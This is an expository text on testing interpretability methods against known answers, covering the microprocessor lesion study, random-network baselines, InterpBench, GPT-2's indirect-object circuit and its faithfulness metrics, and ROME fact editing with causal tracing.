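Nobody has a blueprint of the fly's brain to check an explanation of its compass against. When researchers do not know how a system works, they cannot easily tell whether a method has found the right mechanism or a plausible wrong one. But they can test the method on a system they already understand, as a known-answer control.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer, as if it were a brain. An almost identical chip ran the Atari games console. Another team had dissolved the chip's casing in acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors. This produced a complete wiring diagram, accurate enough for a simulated chip to run commercial games. Jonas and Kording could read or change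 the state of any transistor at any moment, which no neuroscientist can do with the neurons of a brain.

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours, and simulated ten seconds of each. Nobody played the games, because the simulation was too slow and had no joystick hardware. Each behaviour was therefore little more than the game starting up.

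Jonas and Kording took their standard for understanding the chip from computer architecture. A student of the subject can explain that the processor reads one instruction at a time from memory, and that a decoder turns each instruction into signals that switch other modules on or off. If the instruction is to add two numbers, the arithmetic unit takes them from small stores called registers and writes back the sum. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are built from logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. At every level, the student knows how a part's output depends on its input. This is a full mechanistic explanation, although it leaves out what most individual transistors do. A useful analysis should at least lead towards an explanation of this kind.

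### The Donkey Kong transistor

The researchers damaged each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on. They counted a game as failed if the chip never drew its first frame.

| Games that failed | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, so one of them must be slightly wrong.)

Each transistor in the 6502 helps with a simple operation that any program can use, so none is specialised for a game. But a neuroscientist who found a neuron that was necessary for only one of three behaviours might conclude that it was specialised for that behaviour, and by the same reasoning some of the 186 transistors would be "Donkey Kong transistors". Suppose one transistor carries a digit to the next column when the chip adds, and only *Donkey Kong* needs a carry before its first frame. Damaging the transistor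 would stop only *Donkey Kong*, but its function would still be to carry digits. With more games to test, some of the 186 would probably prove necessary for others too.

The rest of the table also needs careful interpretation. A transistor in the top row might be essential a minute into the game. A transistor stuck on permanently joins two wires, which can disturb other parts that use those wires, so some failures may be off-target effects.

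### Recording from the chip

Jonas and Kording next treated each time a transistor switched on as a spike and looked for tuning, much as physiologists do in V1. A few transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn. The researchers examined five of these and knew from the chip's design that none was directly related to brightness. The apparent tuning probably arose because both the transistors' activity and the screen's brightness varied between stages of the game.

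The wiring was more informative. The two applied an algorithm they had developed for brains, which sorts parts by their connections. It separated transistors that store data from those that mostly invert signals and those that control access to the registers. These roles are real, but the algorithm did not show how they fit together to carry out an instruction. It also sorted the transistors into types, although the chip has only one physical kind.

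To find out which regions influence which, the researchers averaged the activity within five regions and tested for Granger causality. A signal *X* "Granger-causes" *Y* if adding *X*'s past to *Y*'s own past improves predictions of *Y*. The test correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds results, and that the decoder affects the chip's status bits. In *Donkey Kong*, however, it also linked two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. As with other analyses of recordings alone, one region can appear to influence another when both share a cause.

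Finally, they used dimension reduction to compress the activity of all 3,510 transistors into six patterns and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some patterns closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed its switching between reading and writing memory. The chip needs both signals to work, but neither explains how it adds. The researchers chose six because that number gave the most interpretable results, a choice that favours patterns a person can name.

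### Was it a fair test?

When Jonas presented the study at a workshop, some neuroscientists said they had come up with the same idea years earlier, while others accused the pair of attacking a straw man, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*.

One objection is that games are poor behaviours for isolating a function, since starting up any game involves most of what the chip can do. Jonas and Kording concede this and write that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. They add that neuroscientists face the same difficulty, because even simple tasks involve attention, perception and movement at once.

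That reply is only partly convincing, because neuroscientists can often compare behaviours that differ in one respect. Wine and Krasne learned what the crayfish's lateral giants do by comparing taps with squeezes. When Jonas and Kording (2017) answered questions online in *PLOS Science Wednesday*, a graduate student in computational neuroscience made a similar point, that researchers can test whether a lesion in a monkey impairs reaching but spares grasping. The three games differ in too many ways to allow such a comparison. In the same discussion, Kording advised designing experiments that separate one behaviour from the rest.

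Critics also object that chips are not brains. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski told Science News that the comparison was "provocative, but misleading". Brains vary from moment to moment, change as they learn and contain spare circuits that can compensate for damage. Jonas and Kording agree that one should be sceptical of generalising from a processor to a brain, but argue that many of the differences make the chip easier to study. It has few parts, all of one kind, and behaves the same way every time. Compensation also can't be hiding much of the effect of damage, because damage to any one of 1,560 transistors, 44% of the total, stops every game.

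Sejnowski's point that a computer's software is separate from its hardware is harder to answer. The program that distinguishes *Donkey Kong* from *Pitfall* is held outside the processor, so searching for a Donkey Kong transistor by lesioning the processor was bound to fail. In a brain, the connections themselves hold what the animal has learned, so a search for neurons specialised for a zebra finch's song might succeed.

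The remaining objection is that a researcher with hypotheses would have chosen better experiments. Someone who suspected that the chip could add would give it sums and look for parts whose activity depended on the numbers. Krakauer and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, argue more generally that explaining behaviour takes precise hypotheses and careful task design as well as neural data. Jonas and Kording accept this too. They could have searched for adders if they had known to expect them, and they describe what they tested as the "naïve use" of standard methods. Their results are therefore evidence against collecting data first and hoping that analysis will reveal the mechanism. Neuroscientists might still be able to understand a microprocessor, since nobody used the first results to design further experiments.

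### Networks that have learned nothing

A method should detect real mechanisms without reporting ones that don't exist. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis identified places in the fish where activity appeared to track the photographs, because it did not correct for the number of tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 1,000 tests will produce about 50 false alarms.

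Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that AI interpretability has the same problem. Their equivalent of the salmon is a neural network with random weights, which has learned nothing. They cite evidence that several kinds of method produce plausible explanations of such networks:

- **Feature attribution**, which highlights the parts of an input that supposedly influenced the output. Some of these maps look equally convincing after researchers randomise the network's weights.
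- **Probes**, which can recover properties of a text from a random network's activity.
- **Sparse autoencoders**, which rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few "features" drawn from a large learned dictionary.
- **Causal methods**, including searches for circuits and attempts to match a network to an algorithm, some of which achieve perfect scores on random networks.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. They scored each feature by having a language model describe the text that activates it, then testing whether the description could be used to identify further examples. In the larger models, features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained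 models. Scores fell to near chance only when the team gave each word, or piece of a word, a new random code every time it appeared.

That last result helps explain the others. Features in the random networks mostly responded to one or a few particular words. A feature that responds only to "salmon" is easy to describe, whether or not the network has learned anything about fish. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, but the standard scores did not capture this difference. Heap and colleagues argue that a high average score does not prove that sparse autoencoders have found anything of value in a trained network, though they do not claim that the autoencoders find nothing of value.

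Random networks can also produce results that are not statistical flukes. Their activity depends on the input, so it carries information about the input in scrambled form, and a probe can learn to unscramble it. Correcting for the number of tests won't remove this effect, because the information is there even though the network never learned to represent it.

Méloux and colleagues therefore propose comparing a trained network with randomised copies of itself. Researchers apply the same method to the trained network and to *B* copies, and calculate

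*p* = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well) / (*B* + 1)

With 20 copies, the trained network must beat all of them to pass the usual 5% threshold, since 1/21 is about 0.048 and 2/21 is about 0.095. The team tried the test with 20 copies on probes of two language models, BERT and Pythia:

| What the probe predicted | Compared with a simple baseline | Compared with randomised copies |
|---|---|---|
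| Whether a film review is positive (BERT) | Every layer did better | No layer clearly did better |
| Parts of speech (BERT) | Most layers did better | Only the middle layers did better |
| Where a named place is (Pythia) | Even the input codes did better | The final layers did better |

In the Pythia test, the copies kept the original model's learned codes for individual words, so the test measured what the later layers had added. A failed test doesn't prove that a network has learned nothing relevant. On film reviews, BERT's advantage over its random copies grew in the later layers, and a test with more copies could detect smaller differences.

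Méloux and colleagues call removing such artefacts "a low bar". A better score on a trained network than on random ones shows that training produced whatever the score measures, but not whether or how the network uses it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) likewise describes randomisation checks on attribution methods as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be uninformative.

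### Building in the right answer

To test whether a method finds the correct circuit, researchers need networks whose circuits they know. The software Tracr can translate a short program into a network, but most of the weights are zero, unlike those of a trained network. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) used such programs as templates for training more realistic networks. They assigned each step of a program to a part of the network. During training, they replaced the activity of a part with its activity on another input, made the matching change in the program, and adjusted the weights until the network and the program gave the same output.

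This alone does not confine the computation to the chosen parts. Suppose the program calculates 3*x* + 2. One part of the network could calculate this while a second adds *x* and a third subtracts it. Patching the first part would always give the expected answer, because the other two cancel out, but patching the second would change the output. The team therefore also patched the unassigned parts and penalised any change in the output. The benchmark contains 86 of these small networks, including one based on a circuit from GPT-2, and researchers have used it to rank methods for finding circuits.

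Even here, the known answer is not quite certain. Replacing an unassigned part's activity with its average had no effect, but setting it to zero sometimes did. Gupta and colleagues suggest either that their circuits may be "not entirely true" or that zeroing is an unreliable test. Their training method lets an unassigned part contribute the same amount on every input, and the network may depend on that constant contribution, just as the four-unit network depends on unit C.

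Each InterpBench network performs only one task and has too few features to test sparse autoencoders. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead generated artificial activity in which each example combined about 20 of 3,200 known features. When all the features were equally common, three of four autoencoder designs reproduced about 67% of the variation in the activity but recovered almost none of the features. The fourth recovered 99.9% of them, so recovering them was possible. When some features were much rarer than others, as they are in language models, the same three designs reproduced 71% of the variation but recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones.

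The team also trained autoencoders on real language models while holding important components of the autoencoders at or near random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of whether changing features alters one chosen property of the model's answer, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. A good score on an intervention test may therefore not show that the model uses those features.

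A method that finds the correct circuit in a network whose circuit is known may still fail on a large language model, where many tasks share the same parts and no one knows the correct circuit. Gupta and colleagues argue that failure is more informative, because a method that cannot find a circuit in a tiny network is unlikely to find one in a large model. But the benchmark can also cause a failure. Some circuit-finding methods rely on gradients, which measure how much a tiny change in a part would change the output. The gradients in the InterpBench networks were unusually small, possibly because of how the team trained the networks, so a gradient-based method could fail there and still work on an ordinary network.

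## The circuit that picks out a name in GPT-2

One of the InterpBench networks imitates a circuit from GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) proposed the original circuit in *Interpretability in the Wild* to explain how GPT-2 small completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary". They called the task indirect object identification, or IOI, because Mary, who receives the drink, is the sentence's indirect object. Their circuit became the model for later circuit claims, and researchers have studied it more than any other in a language model.

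GPT-2 gives every possible next word a score, called a logit. Wang and colleagues measured performance by subtracting the logit for "John" from the logit for "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences with different names, this difference averaged 3.56. A difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other one. The correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

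The team claimed that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads do most of the computation that picks out the name, using a procedure a person could follow: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the one that remains.

### How the heads arrive at "Mary"

An attention head gives a weight to each position in the text so far and copies information from the positions with the highest weights. Researchers say that the head "attends" to those positions. Wang and colleagues sorted the 26 heads into seven classes:

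| Class | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | "went" | Record that the word before was "John" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and pass on its position |
| Induction | 4 | Second "John" | Attend to "went" and pass on the same position |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Final "to" | Direct the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
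| Negative name mover | 2 | Final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Final "to" | Mostly take over if the name movers fail |

Two routes detect the repetition. The duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" directly to the first. The induction heads attend from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first "John", using the record that the previous token heads left there. Both routes pass the position of the first "John" to the S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject"). These heads change what the name movers attend to, so the name movers copy "Mary" and not "John".

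The negative name movers work against the correct answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that they help GPT-2 hedge, since training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

### Path patching

The team found these heads by starting at the output and working backwards. Ordinary activation patching would not have been enough, because changing one head also changes every later head that depends on it. They therefore developed path patching, which measures the effect of one part, the sender, on another part, the receiver, without letting the effect travel through other heads. It takes four runs:

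1. Run the original sentence and save the activity of every head.
2. Run a sentence of the same form with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to", and save the activity again.
3. Run the original sentence with the sender's activity from step 2 and every other head fixed at its activity from step 1. Record what the receiver would get.
4. Run the original sentence once more, give the receiver the recorded input, and let everything after it respond.

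If the logit difference falls, the sender normally helps produce the correct answer through that receiver. When the receiver was the final output, a few heads in the last layers stood out, including the three name movers. The team then made the name movers the receivers, found the S-inhibition heads, and continued in the same way back towards the input.

Wang and colleagues tested each class of heads separately to find out which operation it performs. They calculated what each name mover would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This supports the claim that these heads copy names in general.

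Their most revealing experiment concerned the S-inhibition heads, which could be passing on the repeated name, its position, or both. The team replaced these heads' activity with their activity on altered sentences. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", for example, the repeated name is the same but its first position is different. Patching from such sentences changed the average logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so GPT-2 now favoured the wrong name. Across six combinations, a simple sum described the results:

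logit difference ≈ 2.31*p* + 0.99*t*

Here *p* is 1 if the position signal is original and −1 if it is reversed. The name signal *t* is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for the other name in the sentence. The formula's average error was 7% of the original logit difference. This is better evidence for an operation than an ablation would be, because the heads remained active and the output changed as the explanation predicts.

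The explanation still has gaps. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the duplicate token heads recognise a match, or how the induction heads produce a position signal. They also left GPT-2's MLP layers, the layers of ordinary units that alternate with attention, running in every test of the circuit. Ablating all but the first of these layers destroyed the model's ability to do the task, so the 26 heads are not a complete mechanism by themselves.

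### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To ablate everything outside a circuit, researchers have to put something in place of the original activity, and the usual choices remove different things:

| Ablation | Replacement | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The number 0 | Nothing |
| Mean | The average over a set of reference prompts | Whatever the reference prompts have in common |
| Resampling | The activity on one other prompt | Whatever the two prompts share, plus details of the other prompt |

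Zero ablation also removes any constant activity that later parts of the model depend on. Wang and colleagues instead used mean ablation, replacing a head's output with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names. The output could then still indicate that a name belongs in a certain place, but not which name.

Let *M* be the whole model, *G* the circuit, and *F* the average logit difference. *G* \ *K* means the circuit with a set of heads *K* ablated as well. The first criterion, faithfulness, asks for a small gap between the circuit and the model:

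|*F*(*M*) − *F*(*G*)|

The gap was 0.46, or 13% of 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's performance.

Completeness asks whether the two remain alike when they lose the same heads. For every set *K* within the circuit, the following incompleteness score should be small:

|*F*(*G* \ *K*) − *F*(*M* \ *K*)|

The A-or-B network shows why this matters. Its score is 1 if the output unit fires and 0 if it does not. If a researcher proposes a circuit containing A and C but not B, both the circuit and the whole network score 1 when the input is present, so the circuit is perfectly faithful. When the researcher ablates A in both, the circuit scores 0, but the whole network still scores 1 because B is intact. The incompleteness score is 1, the largest possible, which shows that the circuit is missing something. A circuit that also includes B passes the test whichever units the researcher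 ablates.

The last criterion, minimality, asks whether every head *v* in the circuit is needed. For each one, there should be some set *K* of other heads for which this score is high:

|*F*(*G* \ (*K* ∪ {*v*})) − *F*(*G* \ *K*)|

In the A-or-B network, ablating B alone doesn't change the output, so B would look unnecessary if *K* were empty. If *K* = {A}, A is already ablated, and ablating B as well takes the output from 1 to 0, so B passes the test. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2's redundant heads in the same way. With three of the four S-inhibition heads ablated, the circuit's logit difference was 0.92. Ablating the fourth reduced it to 0.24, a drop of 0.68, or 19% of the model's performance. The effect was at least 1% for every head in the circuit, though barely so for a few. The test is lenient because the researcher needs only one favourable *K* for each head.

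The circuit failed on completeness. Its 26 heads can form about 67 million sets, so the team could only test a sample. Random sets and whole classes of heads produced small scores. But when the team built sets one head at a time, choosing heads that increased the score, some reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the team could not say what was missing from the circuit.

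The researchers also tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backup heads, the negative heads and a few weaker members of other classes. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, probably partly because it omitted heads that lower the correct logit. But tests with random sets of heads easily revealed that it was incomplete, so it was a worse account of what GPT-2 does than the full circuit, despite being more faithful.

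### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads by accident when they ablated all three name movers at once. They expected the task to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated path patching on the ablated model, other heads had become the main contributors. They used an arbitrary cut-off to label eight of these as backup name movers. Four of the eight resemble name movers, while others attend to both names equally or mainly to "John".

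GPT-2 compensates for the loss of its name movers within a single run, without any change to its connections, whereas a monkey with part of its parietal cortex silenced recovered over hundreds of trials. Path patching had revealed the name movers because it holds the other heads at their normal activity, so the backup heads cannot respond.

Mueller sees this as a general problem, because most interpretability methods rely on a version of the philosopher David Lewis's account of causation, in which an effect depends on a cause if the effect would not have occurred without it. By that test, the name movers hardly count as causes, since GPT-2 would have produced "Mary" without them. Lewis himself held that such dependence is enough for causation but not required. Mueller argues that single interventions will systematically miss causes in cases of overdetermination. Strictly speaking, most backup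 heads compensate instead, taking over only when the name movers fail, but the effect on an ablation study is the same.

Mueller adds that causal dependence does not always carry through a chain. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker would not have survived without ducking, and would not have ducked without the boulder, but would have survived without the boulder. A search that keeps only parts with a measurable effect on the final output may therefore omit parts that explain how an intermediate step arises. In a small version of Pythia, a published circuit for continuing numbered lists included a part that promotes the next number, but no earlier parts that feed into it. Mueller repeated the search with that part as the target instead of the output, and found earlier parts that detect particular numbers, then sequences of numbers, then increasing sequences.

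Dropout cannot fully explain backup heads, though Wang and colleagues guessed that it causes them. This training technique switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated single attention layers and found that other layers compensated, even in models trained without dropout. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports the same behaviour in individual heads across several model sizes and families, on ordinary text instead of a specially designed task. The repair was imperfect, as in the IOI task.

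Some of the apparent repair comes from the two negative heads, which normally push down the name that the name movers promote and push less when the name movers are ablated. *Copy Suppression* (2023) measured how much each later head's contribution changed after ablation of the three name movers, and the negative heads accounted for 39% of the total repair. Signals from the name movers also normally reduce the backup heads' attention to the correct name, so removing those signals lets the backup heads attend to it and raise its logit.

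### How the ablation changes the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined how much the IOI circuit's 87% depended on the way Wang and colleagues measured it. They compared seven earlier studies of circuits and other localised effects, and found that no two used exactly the same method. They then retested the IOI circuit, changing one part of the method at a time.

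Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation. Ablating heads at every position in the sentence also gave lower scores than sparing them at the positions where they are part of the circuit. Ablating connections instead of whole heads gave much higher scores, and it is a narrower change because it alters the input to only one later part of the model instead of all of them. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions, so ablating connections at those positions is the closest test of their claim. The median score in that test was well over 100%, which means the circuit favoured the correct name more strongly than GPT-2 does.

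The circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average the logit differences before comparing the circuit with the model or score each prompt and then average. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 2 and 1. Averaging first gives 2.25 for the model and 1.5 for the circuit, a score of 67%. Scoring each prompt separately gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues obtained substantially higher scores by averaging the percentages.

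The averages also hide large differences between prompts. The middle half of the IOI circuit's scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of per cent. A circuit can therefore match GPT-2 on average because scores that are too high on some prompts offset scores that are too low on others.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation method partly determines which task the circuit has to perform. Zero ablation removes the information that a name should come next, so the circuit must include the parts that compute it. Mean ablation supplies that information, so the circuit only has to select between the names. The two methods therefore test different claims, and neither is wrong.

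The same ambiguity can make a search method look worse than it is. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny network, compiled from a program, that calculates what proportion of the letters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information but resampling preserves it, so the connection belongs to the correct circuit only under zero ablation. Earlier researchers had tested algorithms that search by resampling against the zero-ablation circuit, and the algorithms seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation to define the correct circuit and to search for it, all three algorithms found it perfectly.

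### Strict tests and unusual sentences

A score of 87% is hard to interpret without knowing what a bad circuit would score. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the criteria for a good circuit into statistical tests. Three of them describe an ideal circuit:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the whole model should outscore each other about equally often.
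- **Independence.** Once the circuit is ablated, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the model's original performance.
- **Minimality.** Removing any connection from the circuit should do more damage than removing a connection that the researchers added at random.

The IOI circuit failed all three tests. The circuits of two networks compiled from programs passed them all, so the standard is achievable. The equivalence result is unsurprising, because a circuit that recovers 87% of the model's performance on average will probably perform worse than the full model on most prompts. We learn more from the failed independence test, which means that the rest of GPT-2 still carries information relevant to the task.

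Shi and colleagues could also remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections with little effect on its faithfulness. This does not contradict Wang and colleagues' minimality result, which was about heads and allowed them to ablate a head's substitutes before testing the head itself. A connection that matters only after other parts fail will look unnecessary when the circuit is intact.

More lenient tests compared the circuit with random ones. The IOI circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits that kept 90% of the model's connections, so Wang and colleagues had clearly found something real. Ablating it also did more damage than ablating a random circuit of the same size. But under resampling, ablating the entire model did less damage than ablating the circuit alone. Shi and colleagues therefore warn against judging a circuit only by how much damage ablating it does.

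Wang and colleagues also tested the explanation on unusual sentences. If GPT-2 finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should confuse it. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and GPT-2 then preferred "John" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the increase. The explanation had correctly predicted a weakness, although the team conceded that someone could have found it without knowing the circuit.

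On the same sentences, the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", which the original analysis had not covered. Niels uit de Bos and Adrià Garriga-Alonso later searched for and found inputs on which published circuits give different outputs from their models. A circuit's faithfulness on one set of sentences is therefore weak evidence about how it will behave on others.

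### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Finding the IOI circuit by hand took a lot of work. Researchers have since automated the search, but they still use the published circuits as reference answers. In *MechRL*, for example, Khadka (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a program that removes connections from GPT-2, rewarding it for small circuits that remain faithful. Khadka then checked whether the results contained the heads earlier researchers had found. Such methods depend on faithfulness being a good guide to which circuit is better.

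Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested that assumption. They used the IOI task and three others with published circuits: comparing years, completing software documentation and forming acronyms. They ran four automated methods 30 times on each task. ACDC removes connections one at a time, EAP and EAP-IG estimate each connection's importance from gradients, and Edge-SP learns which connections to keep. They made every circuit the same size as the published one, since a larger circuit would usually preserve more behaviour. They then compared each pair of different circuits that the same method found for the same task.

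Each circuit received two scores, on separate sets of 100 prompts. The faithfulness score *F* measures how closely the circuit's probabilities for all possible outputs match the model's. The behaviour score *Q* is the percentage of prompts on which the circuit gives the same answer as the model (in the year task, a correct answer). A pair is misranked if circuit B behaves better than circuit W but W has the higher faithfulness score:

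*Q*(B) > *Q*(W) but *F*(W) > *F*(B)

With resampling, this happened in 13.2% of pairs from Edge-SP, 15.9% from EAP, 20.6% from ACDC and 24.4% from EAP-IG. The published IOI circuit gave GPT-2's answer on 99% of test prompts, but in 23 of 30 comparisons, an EAP-IG circuit that matched GPT-2 less often had a better faithfulness score.

Most of the losses were small. Half of the misranked pairs differed by no more than 0.67 percentage points. Geng and colleagues tested each prompt with three different replacements, so in most of the tasks 0.67 points is two answers out of 300, and another set of prompts might have reversed the order. Only 36 of the 5,316 pairs were misranked with a loss of five points or more.

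The two scores can disagree even when both are correct. For example, if the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.55 and "John" 0.45, a circuit that gives "Mary" 0.49 chooses the wrong name, while one that gives "Mary" 0.95 chooses the right one. Geng and colleagues' main faithfulness score uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*), where *p* is the model's probability for each output and *q* is the circuit's. The divergence is about 0.01 for the first circuit and 0.69 for the second, so the first scores as far more faithful despite choosing the wrong name. However, two other faithfulness scores, based on the margin between right and wrong answers, misranked pairs about as often.

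Cruder ablation gives stronger evidence of serious misranking. Geng and colleagues also made circuits without any search, by swapping some of a published circuit's connections for others. In the year task, the misranking rate for these circuits was 4.4% with resampling and 53.4% with zero ablation. The circuit ranked higher under zero ablation did worse by 25.5 points on average.

The team's explanation is that, after ablation, the remaining parts receive incorrect signals from outside the circuit. A circuit may score well because it still works despite those signals, not because it contains the right parts. Similarly, HVC in the zebra finches stopped working normally without input from Nif.

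To test this explanation, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs in which the behaviour scores differed by at least half a point, half of them from InterpBench networks. They left the circuits unchanged but restored some of the outside signals to their values in the intact model. They tried up to 50 random selections of signals for each pair and counted a success only if the same selection corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. They succeeded for 96 pairs. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of signals was enough.

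This shows that the altered signals can determine which circuit scores higher. It is weaker evidence that they caused the ranking errors, because the team ran no matched controls. Restoring signals in correctly ranked pairs as well would show whether the procedure tends to correct rankings or just reorders circuits with similar scores. Some of the restored signals may also give the circuit information it could not have computed itself.

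*Q* has the same weakness as the score it is used to check. Geng and colleagues measured it while resampling everything outside the circuit, so a circuit with a better *Q* may just be less disrupted by resampled signals. *Q* does track damage to the published circuits. After the team replaced 75% of the IOI circuit's connections, average agreement with GPT-2 fell from 99% to 48%. But *Q* may still be unreliable for choosing between circuits that differ by a fraction of a point, and Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without containing its mechanism. Wang and colleagues' experiment on the position signal largely avoids the resampling problem, because it changed the activity of four heads and let the rest of GPT-2 run as usual.

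## Finding and editing facts in language models

To complete "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle", a language model needs something it learned in training, whereas GPT-2 can find "Mary" in the sentence it is completing. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where language models store such facts, then edited individual facts there. They took the success of the edits as evidence that they had found the right places. Later studies have weakened that inference, because an edit can change a model's answer without changing the mechanism that normally produces the answer.

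### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues located facts in GPT-2 XL, a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights, by a form of activation patching called causal tracing. It takes three runs:

1. Run the prompt normally and save every activation.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the numbers that encode the subject, "Space Needle". The model will probably now answer wrongly.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one saved activation, at one layer and one position in the text. Let everything after it respond.

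The effect of restoring an activation *h* is the probability of the correct answer that it recovers:

effect = *P*(Seattle | noise, *h* restored) − *P*(Seattle | noise)

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one activation in layer 15, at the end of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Activations in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, because the model is about to produce its answer from them. The large effect at the end of the subject's name was a new discovery. MLP layers contributed up to 6.6 points there, and attention only 1.6.

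The team also restored activations while holding the MLP layers at that position in their noisy state. Restoring activations in the lowest layers then had little effect, but restoring those in higher layers still worked, so the MLP layers in between seemed essential. Meng and colleagues proposed that these layers receive a representation of the subject and output what the model has learned about it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt.

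Causal tracing shows which activations are sufficient to restore the answer, but not which weights hold the fact, since an activation in layer 15 includes what all the earlier layers added.

### The rank-one edit

To test their proposal, Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes one weight matrix in one MLP layer. This matrix, *W*, turns the activity of the layer's units into the layer's output. The researchers treat *W* as a lookup table in which a key *k*, the activity that represents the subject, retrieves a value *v*, the subject's properties.

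The researchers obtain the key by averaging the subject's activity over 50 short random lead-ins. They then search for a value *v*\* that makes the model give the new answer while barely changing how it continues "Space Needle is a". The new matrix is

*W*′ = *W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*)(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*)

where *C* records how keys vary in ordinary text. Suppose that *C* has no effect (it is the identity matrix) and the key is (1, 0). The input (1, 0) now produces exactly *v*\*, the input (0, 1) produces the same output as before, and (0.5, 0.5) receives half of the change. The edit is "rank-one" because it adds a single column multiplied by a single row.

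The team used ROME to insert 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. The new answer almost always became more probable than the old one, and it did so on 96.4% of paraphrased prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should have left alone, the correct answer was still more probable than the false one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary retraining of a single layer reduced that figure to 40.4%.

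Edits generalised best at the end of the subject's name and in the middle layers, with a peak at layer 18. This roughly matched the causal tracing results, and Meng and colleagues concluded that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

### Tracing does not predict where edits work

That comparison used averages over many facts. If edits work because they reach the place where a fact is stored, the match should also hold for individual facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved:

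rewrite score = (*p*after − *p*before) / (1 − *p*before)

Causal tracing placed many of the facts outside layers 4–9, the layers researchers usually edit. Yet ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. At layer 6, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

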